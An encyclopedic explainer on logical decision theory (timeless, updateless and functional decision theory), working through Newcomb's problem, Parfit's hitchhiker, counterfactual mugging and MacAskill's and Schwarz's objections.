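# Logical decision theory: timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

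## Newcomb's problem and the other cases that motivate the theory

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories of rational choice on which an agent should decide as though it determines the logical output of its decision algorithm. The decision algorithm is the procedure that takes the agent from its beliefs and goals to a choice. Its logical output is the answer the procedure gives as a matter of mathematics, just as 6288 + 1048 comes to 7336 on every working calculator. If a copy of the agent runs the same procedure elsewhere, or someone has accurately predicted the procedure's output, the agent therefore treats the copy's act or the prediction as determined by its choice, along with the effects of its own movements.

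The wording of the rule comes from *Logical decision theories*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital where Eliezer Yudkowsky described this family of theories under that name. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Most of the people who developed the theories worked there or talked with people who did.

The theories are older than the label "logical decision theory". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the first to 13 August 2009, when the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started that February. Dai opened by saying that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon. Dai's proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT). In its settled form, UDT uses the agent's beliefs from before any observation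 to choose a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. Yudkowsky replied within a week with a sketch, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and published a full paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, in 2010. Timeless decision theory (TDT) adds the output of the agent's algorithm to a causal model of the world. Arbital's introductions for economists, computer scientists and philosophers came later, and in October 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* made the case to academic philosophers under another name, functional decision theory (FDT).

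Writers use the names LDT and FDT inconsistently. Arbital treats FDT as one variant of LDT. But in a comment under William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the MIRI researcher Abram Demski described FDT as an umbrella term for MIRI-style decision theories and said its vagueness was partly deliberate. He repeated the point in a conversation that his colleague Rob Bensinger published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, where he counted TDT as roughly one version of FDT. Bensinger disagreed, because he thought the term covered theories like UDT but was never meant to include TDT. He said it was coined partly because "UDT" had come to mean several different things over the years and seemed unlikely to catch on. LDT is the safer name for the whole family, and FDT for the theory in the 2017 paper.

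### Two ways to suppose an act

Nearly everyone in this debate, including LDT's defenders, accepts that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability on the supposition that the agent does the act. The disagreement is about what "on the supposition" means.

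Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes and U(o) is the utility of each. Causal decision theory (CDT) changes one term. It puts in the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent did the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o)

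The boxed arrow means "if it were that …, it would be that …". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, both theories let the probabilities depend on the option, but CDT takes that dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential.

Philosophers usually distinguish the two readings with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination, which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* also uses. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true, since Kennedy was shot. To assess it, we suppose we have learned that Oswald was innocent and combine that with everything else we know. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is true only if a second gunman stood ready. To assess it, we hold fixed everything before Oswald's decision, change the decision, and work out what would have followed.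 EDT evaluates an act in the first way and CDT in the second.

Even in an ordinary choice, what an action is evidence of can differ from what it would cause. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer.

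In most decisions, an act correlates only with the things it causes, and the two formulas give the same number. They give different numbers in Newcomblike problems, where something outside the agent correlates with the agent's choice but is not caused by it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her prediction and left. Dollars stand for utility, so the problem doesn't depend on how much the agent cares about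 money.

EDT recommends taking only box B. Given that the agent does so, box B has a 99% chance of being full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent takes both boxes, that chance is 1%, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

CDT recommends taking both boxes. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B, so the probability that it is full is some number *p* whatever she chooses. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, for every value of *p*. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument because two-boxing pays more whether box B is full or empty. But a good predictor can foresee which agents will accept the argument and leave box B empty for them, so they usually get only $1,000.

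Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, quotes him as saying that large numbers on each side thought the other half was "just being silly." The split doesn't depend on an almost infallible predictor. With these prizes, EDT recommends taking one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, and MacAskill notes that some Newcomb problem can be constructed with any predictor that beats chance.

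### The same problem with a twin

Yudkowsky and Soares pose the puzzle without a predictor, as a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The agent and her twin are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

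The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem over again. The payoffs make the match easy to see, with the twin's move in the place of the predictor's:

| The agent's choice | Box B is full, or the twin cooperates | Box B is empty, or the twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

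Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so CDT defects. EDT cooperates, because cooperating is excellent evidence that the twin has cooperated too. Twins who both follow CDT therefore get $1,000 each, while twins who both follow EDT get $1,000,000 each. Philosophers still argue over whether every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, since in some of them the players know too little about each other for the correlation to hold. It is hard to deny that the dilemma is a Newcomb problem when the players know they are twins.

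The twin case introduces a source of correlation that also occurs in ordinary life. Arbital gives the example of an election in which the count stands at 50,220 votes to 50,833. One more vote for the losing side would not change the result, so an economist who reasons causally will tell its supporters that voting is a waste of time. Yet many of those supporters are deciding whether to vote on much the same grounds, and will tend to decide alike. As in the twin case, the question is whether a voter may take the others' votes into account when deciding whether to cast her own, but here more people are involved and the correlations are much weaker.

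### The smoking lesion and the case against EDT

So far, EDT looks like the better theory, since its followers end up with more money in both problems. Many philosophers still reject it, usually because of a case where it seems sensible to ignore the correlation between act and outcome.

The smoking lesion problem combines two examples that the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave. In the first, published in 1980 and quoted by Timelines Wiki, a lesion in the artery wall, rather than cholesterol, hardens the arteries, and the lesion also makes people eat more cholesterol. Skyrms thought that a man who believed this would be a fool to turn down Eggs Benedict in order to "make it the case" that he had no lesion. The second example came from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had once suggested that a common genetic cause might explain why smokers get lung cancer. Later writers merged the two.

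In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

Under CDT she should smoke, because smoking is worth an extra $1,000 whether or not she has the lesion. Under EDT she should abstain. If smokers almost always have the lesion and abstainers almost never do, the expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem: $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. But abstaining has no effect on whether she has the lesion. The EDT agent gives up a pleasure only to avoid bad news, which Lewis called managing the news.

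This case is a weaker objection to EDT than its fame suggests. Its best-known rebuttal is the "tickle defence" of the philosopher Ellery Eells. An agent with the lesion presumably notices that she wants to smoke. Once she has taken account of that craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT lets her smoke. Demski even says that EDT and CDT do the same thing here. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem badly confused. If everybody in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion for EDT to take into account.

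Proponents of the theory prefer a case from Soares and Benja Fallenstein, the "XOR blackmail". A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and highly accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to her asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. After receiving the letter, the EDT agent reasons that if she pays she has no termites, and if she refuses she does, so she pays. The CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on termites. A tickle defence does not help EDT, since the correlation remains even if the agent knows her own mind perfectly. The case is much better evidence against EDT than the smoking lesion, because payers have termites as often as refusers do and also lose $1,000 whenever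 they don't have them.

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem are parallel, so a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and abstain. This parallel would support CDT by making one-boxing another case of managing the news. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a CDT agent who is offered two binding contracts. The first commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the prediction. The second commits her to abstaining from cigarettes and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She signs the first because doing so makes the predictor far more likely to fill the box. She rejects the second because signing it would not lower her risk of cancer. The two cases therefore differ even by CDT's own standards, which leaves room for a theory such as LDT that recommends taking one box and smoking.

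### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent who followed EDT in some of the cases above and CDT in the others could get through them all without losing money. Switching doesn't help in the next case, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Yudkowsky cited it in his 2009 sketch as one in which both theories lose.

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent cares only about herself and attaches no value to keeping promises. Should she pay once she is in the city?

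Once in the city, the CDT agent refuses to pay because paying cannot make her any safer. The EDT agent also refuses. She already knows that she got the ride, so paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. Both theories therefore assign $1,000,000 to refusing and $999,000 to paying. But an agent who can reason this way in the city can also foresee in the desert that she will. She cannot sincerely promise to pay, the driver notices, and she dies.

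Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 and death is worth 0, and the driver misjudges payers and refusers alike 1% of the time. Someone who would pay gets the ride with probability 0.99 and has an expected value of 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. Someone who would refuse gets it only when the driver misjudges them, and has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. This calculation compares two kinds of person as the driver finds them in the desert, whereas CDT and EDT compare two acts in the city. Most of the argument over LDT is about which comparison a theory of rational choice should make.

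Defenders of two-boxing often complain that Newcomb's predictor is contrived to reward irrational people. Arbital points out that this complaint applies poorly to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, who has an ordinary motive. She wants $1,000 and has no use for a passenger who won't pay.

Even so, the driver's problem is a Newcomb problem. In 2006 Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, described a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in box A behind. The ride corresponds to the full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000. Set side by side, the outcomes are these:

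| What happens | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable prediction; the agent gives up the $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Favourable prediction; the agent keeps the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Unfavourable prediction | $0 | $1,000 |

Assuming that an agent who finds box B empty takes box A, each figure on the right is $1,000 more than the one on the left. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option is better. With a 99% accurate predictor, agents who would leave the $1,000 expect $990,010 and those who would take it expect $11,000. Both amounts are $1,000 more than the corresponding figures for the hitchhiker.

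Under both CDT and EDT, the agent takes the two full boxes. Under EDT she takes only box B when it is opaque, but here she takes both because she can see the million. As Arbital explains, if she finds herself taking both, she will conclude that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, and the money will still be there.

Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay and also that anyone looking at two full boxes should take both. Given the table, it is hard to defend both judgements. Yudkowsky and Soares, who would pay the driver and leave the $1,000, attribute the difference to framing. One story draws attention to death in the desert and the other to money left in a box, and cheating a rescuer feels wrong in a way that disappointing a predictor doesn't. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds in *On Functional Decision Theory* that it is rational to take both boxes, even though almost everyone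 who takes one gets a million dollars and most people who take both get $1,000.

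## How the theories in the family compute a choice

TDT and FDT use causal graphs, as CDT already did, but change one step of the method. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized these graphs. Each node in a graph is a variable, such as the agent's act or the contents of box B, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The agent's probabilities specify how each variable depends on the ones with arrows into it.

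To work out what would happen if a variable took a certain value, the agent intervenes on it, which Pearl writes as do(variable = value). The agent sets the variable to that value and ignores whatever would normally have caused it. The agent then follows the arrows outward from the variable and recomputes each node they lead to, leaving every other node unchanged.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition before the game influences both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in box B. Under CDT, she evaluates each act by intervening on it in the causal graph. No arrow runs from the act to box B, so setting the act never changes the chance that the box is full, and two-boxing always has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

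### A node for the algorithm's output

TDT adds a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. In Arbital's version of the graph, arrows run from this node to the prediction and to the agent's decision an hour later. The agent intervenes on the new node instead of her decision, and otherwise follows Pearl's rules. If she sets the output to "one box", her decision and the prediction both change to match, and box B is probably full.

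The new node represents the answer to the mathematical question of what this procedure returns given these inputs. While deliberating, the agent doesn't know the answer, just as someone can understand how a calculator works without knowing the sum it will display. But she can assign probabilities to the possible answers. Yudkowsky therefore presented TDT as a way to represent uncertainty about computations whose results correlate.

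These arrows represent a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares later called *subjunctive dependence*. The behaviour of two physical systems subjunctively depends on a function when both systems compute it. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other shows 7336 too, though neither affects the other. A calculator built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves would also show 7336, so the match doesn't depend on the inventors that calculators on Earth have in common.

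Other correlations don't count as subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris buyer had chosen green. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

Newcomb's predictor resembles the second calculator. She has a model of the agent, perhaps in her head or on a computer, that gives nearly the same answers as the agent's own procedure. Her occasional errors weaken the dependence but don't remove it. The lesion in the smoking problem contains no model of anyone's choice, so under FDT the agent ignores the correlation between the lesion and smoking.

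### The formula, worked through

The FDT rule looks very like the CDT one:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution and x is what she has observed. G is her graph, which for FDT must represent logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence. V is the utility of the outcome, E(V | …) is its expected value under the supposition after the bar, and argmaxₐ gives the act *a* that makes this value highest.

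FDT(P, G, x) stands for the act the agent chooses on the left of the equals sign, and for the variable in her model that represents her own procedure's output on the right. She can reason about that variable without knowing its value. The self-reference is not a problem, because the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the variable to "one box" makes the agent take one box and gives box B a 99% chance of being full. Setting it to "two boxes" makes her take both and lowers that chance to 1%. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, although Yudkowsky and Soares's paper misprints the first as $999,000 in its EDT calculation.

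An agent who knows she follows FDT takes only box B, even though she is 99% sure that it is full. She evaluates two-boxing by setting her procedure's output to "two boxes", and in that scenario box B is probably empty. The objection that she should take both boxes assumes that two-boxing would add $1,000 to what she now expects.

FDT differs from EDT in the smoking problem, where the graph has no arrow from the procedure's output to the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it slightly dislike smoking. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Suppose she does have it, and assigns probability *p* to having it. Changing her procedure's output doesn't change *p*, so smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, and she smokes.

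### Why the agent still pays in the city

The two formulas also treat observations differently. The CDT formula contains the condition Obs = x, so the agent discards every possibility in which she saw something else. The FDT formula has no such condition, and x appears only in the name of the variable she sets.

For Parfit's hitchhiker, the graph has one node for what the procedure returns in the city and another for what it returns in the desert. The agent learns from arriving in the city which node to set, but her calculation still includes the scenarios in which the driver leaves her behind. The driver probably foresees payment if she sets the city node to "pay", and probably leaves her in the desert if she sets it to "refuse". The expected values are the same as before the rescue, $989,010 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, so she pays even after it.

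As Arbital describes the case, the agent standing in the city concludes that if she hadn't chosen to pay, she would have died in the desert. She knows she is alive, and is working out what would follow if her procedure had a different output.

Schwarz points out that this separates FDT from any theory about what would happen if the agent performed an act. The agent sometimes judges an act entirely by scenarios in which she never performs it. If the driver is infallible, for example, she judges refusing to pay by a scenario in which she never reaches the city. Schwarz recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares stop describing FDT as a view about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and say openly that the supposition concerns FDT's output. This is good advice because the formula already works that way.

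### Counterfactual mugging and the choice of policies

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Timelines Wiki dates to 19 March 2009, describes an agent who would get nothing for her money, unlike the hitchhiker, who has had her ride when she pays. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and the coin came up tails. It asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She had no warning, so she could not commit to paying beforehand, and she will never meet Omega again.

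Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100, so CDT and EDT agents refuse.

TDT's answer is less clear, and LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls it undefined. On the usual reading, the agent takes the result of the coin flip as given before she intervenes, so she refuses to pay. A TDT agent does pay the driver, because the ride depended on the driver's prediction and therefore on her algorithm. The coin didn't depend on her algorithm, so once she has taken tails as given, no output of hers brings heads back into the calculation.

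Under UDT the agent pays. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai imagines the agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as input, and the world as a larger program that calls the agent's program at certain points. For each output she could give on her present input, the agent considers how the world-program would run. She keeps the runs in which she would have received a different input. In Dai's first example, the mugging, the agent starts with $100. If Omega makes no mistakes, paying leaves her with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves her with $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. An agent who applies the 2017 FDT formula also pays, because she never conditions on tails.

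An agent who never updates can still use evidence, as Dai's second example shows. Someone draws balls one at a time from an urn holding five red and five white, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. She wants the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. Her best plan is to say 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on, which are the same answers that ordinary updating gives. The two methods differ only in cases like the mugging, where what the agent does given one observation affects what happens to her given a different one.

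Dai's first version chose an output only for the input that the agent had actually received. This can fail when copies of an agent need to coordinate. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, win a prize only if they choose different letters. A copy that considers only its own output has no reason to prefer A to B. A policy such as "A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2" wins every time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the revised version, which Dai had proposed in a later post. Before looking at any input, the agent computes for every policy *f*

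EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E runs over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the best policy and then does whatever that policy assigns to the input she receives. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to formulate FDT with policies, and used single acts in their paper only to simplify the exposition.

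Whether anyone should pay Omega is a separate question. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, tries to make advice like paying Omega easier to accept by basing it instead on something like cooperation with one's past self. On that view, the agent's reason for paying doesn't come from decision theory.

### What follows from a false output?

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) named policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two then-recent insights that pointed to promising research. Policy selection now has an exact formula. Logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if an algorithm had an output it doesn't have, are much harder to define.

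Each version of the theory leaves part of this computation undefined. McAllister's formula needs the probabilities M(f, E), which in Dai's post come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he assumed but did not describe. FDT needs a graph that shows what else would change if the procedure's output changed. But if the procedure returns "one box" on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, so supposing that it returns "two boxes" means supposing something logically impossible, such as 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

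Schwarz doubts that a good account exists. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If supposing works the same way here, the false supposition that FDT outputs "two boxes" implies that box B is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and every other claim as well.

The graph provides a partial answer, because an agent who intervenes on a node changes one value and recomputes the nodes downstream, without deducing anything from a false statement. She meets no contradiction unless the graph also includes the mathematics that fixes her real output. But she still needs a way to construct the graph. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody had done the same for logical arrows when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, and they weren't sure that Pearl's framework could accommodate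 them. Arbital also expresses doubt that TDT's graphs can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

Schwarz also argues that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. While she supposes that FDT has a different output, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that FDT doesn't have that output. The laws of probability forbid being certain of premises while rejecting what they entail. Demski replies, in his comments on MacAskill's critique, that MIRI's work on *logical induction* largely deals with this. Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything one's knowledge entails. He concedes that it hasn't produced the logical counterfactuals FDT needs. So far it has yielded only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT's.

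Schwarz also worries about whether FDT's outputs in other problems would stay the same if its output in this problem were different. If they would not, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

He asks why the agent can't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which involves no impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines having used a different decision function. They object that the predictor predicted her actual function, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently from how it does. The objection is convincing for a twin, whose procedure wouldn't change because the agent's did. It is weaker for a predictor who studied the agent herself, since if her function had been different, the predictor would have studied a different agent.

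Their more general reply is that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may be impossible. FDT agents also need to answer only a narrow kind of question, such as how a prediction would differ if their procedure returned something else, and people answer such questions every day. This shows that usable rules of thumb exist, but not that there is a correct answer for them to approximate. Also, a mathematician who wonders about an open conjecture doesn't yet know whether it is true, whereas an agent who has finished deliberating knows that her procedure didn't return the other option.

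### Which systems run the same algorithm?

MacAskill's objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* would remain even if someone solved the logical problem. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign means the same there as here, but it runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation if the sign's meaning is reversed. MacAskill thinks no further fact about the two machines settles which description is right. If so, no fact settles whether Newcomb's predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and whether FDT recommends one box or two depends on how someone chooses to read the symbols.

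Looser standards for what counts as running an algorithm create the opposite problem. If we can match physical states to steps of a computation freely enough, some part of the US economy might count as running FDT. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

Demski agrees that a successful account must rule this out, and calls doing so one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he thinks we have other reasons to need facts about which computations are running. In his view, whether an organism is suffering depends on its computations, so denying that there are such facts causes problems well beyond decision theory. That reply will persuade only people who already hold a computational theory of mind.

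MacAskill also describes predictors who don't model the agent at all. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only that the agent is Scottish. Because the predictor isn't running the agent's algorithm or anything like it, FDT would seem to treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most predictions about people work this way, and that FDT would therefore recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, although one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason to adopt it.

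Demski is willing to take both boxes against a predictor that crude. He adds that nationality might still be connected with reasoning. Perhaps a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they decide, and if the agent is one of them, a different choice by her would go with different choices by the rest of them. The link might well be too weak to change the prediction. MacAskill replies to the first point that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. He is right about the usual intuition, which comes from seeing that one-boxers end up rich. FDT's defenders can avoid the conflict only by giving up some of the cases that made the theory attractive.

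Demski grants that the lack of a definition would be damning if some other theory could do without one, but he doesn't think any can. If physics is mathematical, he argues, CDT's suppositions about physical events are also suppositions about mathematics. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when a causal decision theorist imagines taking one box while everything except the act's effects stays fixed, she imagines her act changing but not the output of her decision function. They compare this to imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for a sum that still equals 7336. Schwarz rejects the comparison because, he says, the agent's decision function does output one-boxing in the scenario the causal decision theorist imagines, and only the prediction stays as it was.

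## Is this rational choice? The argument and the philosophers' objections

Even a complete account of logical counterfactuals would settle only what LDT recommends. An agent could still ask why she should follow the recommendation when it costs her $1,000, or her life. LDT's defenders answer mainly by pointing to results. Their argument has three premises:

1. We should judge a theory of rational choice by how much utility its followers get in fair problems.
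2. Newcomblike problems are fair, because the predictor cares what the agent chooses and not why.
3. LDT's followers get the most utility in these problems.

In a passage that MacAskill quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hearing that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think supporters of every theory would be pleased, because she will get more of what she wants. Yudkowsky and Soares would find it strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

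### Good acts and good agents

MacAskill objects that the example of the daughter concerns what kind of agent to be, not which act is rational. He compares this to chess, where a player wins by checkmate but will play badly if she thinks about nothing else. She also needs rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. In the same way, a standard for judging acts can differ from the best procedure for choosing them. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so showing that FDT is a better procedure wouldn't refute either.

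He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure, because which procedure is best depends on what the world is like. In a world that burned FDT's followers at the stake, any other theory would be better. A human brain also couldn't do the calculations. People mostly use rough rules of thumb, and he is glad that they do.

His alternative, *Global CDT*, applies CDT to acts, characters, rules and anything else we can evaluate. On this view, defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, provided other people can tell what sort of person she is or her past behaviour affects her later opportunities. MacAskill thinks much the same holds for blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

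Global CDT's advice about character matches LDT's only where character has useful effects. If an agent plays her twin once and nobody else ever finds out, being a cooperator causes nothing good, and Global CDT gives her no reason to be one. The July 2026 proposal to read LDT as a theory of commitment raises a similar difficulty about counterfactual mugging. An agent who first thinks about her dispositions after the coin has landed tails can only lose by being someone who pays.

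Demski replies that separating acts from procedures doesn't remove the conflict between them. A CDT agent who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over CDT, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. Demski thinks the best procedure should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. MacAskill sees nothing wrong with a rational disposition that sometimes produces an irrational act. The daughter example supports FDT as a theory of rational acts only if Demski is right that the best procedure should lead to the best acts.

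### Is the predictor unfair?

The philosopher James Joyce defends two-boxing in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) with a conversation that Arbital quotes. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and gets nothing else, while Irene refuses it and gets $1,000,000. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that the predictor knew her type, so the million was never there and $1,000 was the most she could get. Rachel admits she wishes she were Irene's type, but Joyce writes that this is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

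Arbital answers the charge that Newcomb's predictor is unfair by describing two predictors that would be. One hits CDT agents with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. The other fills box B only for agents who take one box because "one-boxing" comes first alphabetically. Newcomb's predictor fills box B for anyone who will take one box, whatever their reason.

Arbital also denies that Rachel's type is beyond her control. Her type is the answer her decision procedure gives, and she is working out that answer as she deliberates. It doesn't matter that facts about her type already held in the past. Drescher points out that a person who raises a hand today settles whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to the hand going up. This is a good reply to Rachel's claim that she is powerless over her type. It is a weaker reply to her other point, that taking the $1,000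 leaves her $1,000 richer whatever is in the box.

Schwarz objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares define fairness. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Schwarz says that if "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in a box that the agent can't affect. FDT does better only on a special reading of "depends", which Schwarz considers tailored to FDT.

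The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a related point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026). In the smoking lesion problem, EDT's followers, who abstain from smoking, are healthier on average than other people, so a simple count of results favours EDT. The natural reply is that the abstainers were luckier to begin with. If everyone switched to EDT, just as many people would have the lesion, and nobody would enjoy smoking. This reply is correct, but it measures success by what would happen if people chose differently, and the theories disagree about how to work that out.

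Arbital accepts that each theory has its own class of fair problems. For CDT, a problem is fair if the results depend only on the agent's physical act. LDT also counts problems as fair when the results depend on what the agent is disposed to do. Arbital argues that LDT's followers therefore do well in a wider range of problems, though it admits an exception. In this case, someone bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm outputs picking up a certain $20 bill. The outputs of other algorithms make no difference, so a CDT agent loses nothing by taking the bill and sees nothing unfair in the problem.

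Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar difficulty. In one game, anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent is punished. That agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. They consider the game unfair to the FDT agent, but have no general method for constructing an equivalent game that is unfair to a different agent. Until someone finds one, the claim that FDT does best in every fair problem rests on a list of examples.

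### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill's *Bomb* is meant to show that agents who follow FDT can do terribly even when judged by utility. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor left a note saying that the simulation took Right. It makes a wrong prediction only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

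CDT and EDT both recommend Right, but FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision procedure returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb.

Let D be the dollar equivalent of what she would lose by burning to death. If the predictor foresees what she would do on seeing the bomb, the expected costs before the prediction are:

Policy of taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

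Policy of taking Right: about $100

Left is the better policy if D is less than $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times the world's yearly economic output. People accept much larger risks of death to save much less than $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop. But once the agent sees the bomb, she loses D by taking Left and $100 by taking Right. FDT violates a principle MacAskill proposes, *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility.

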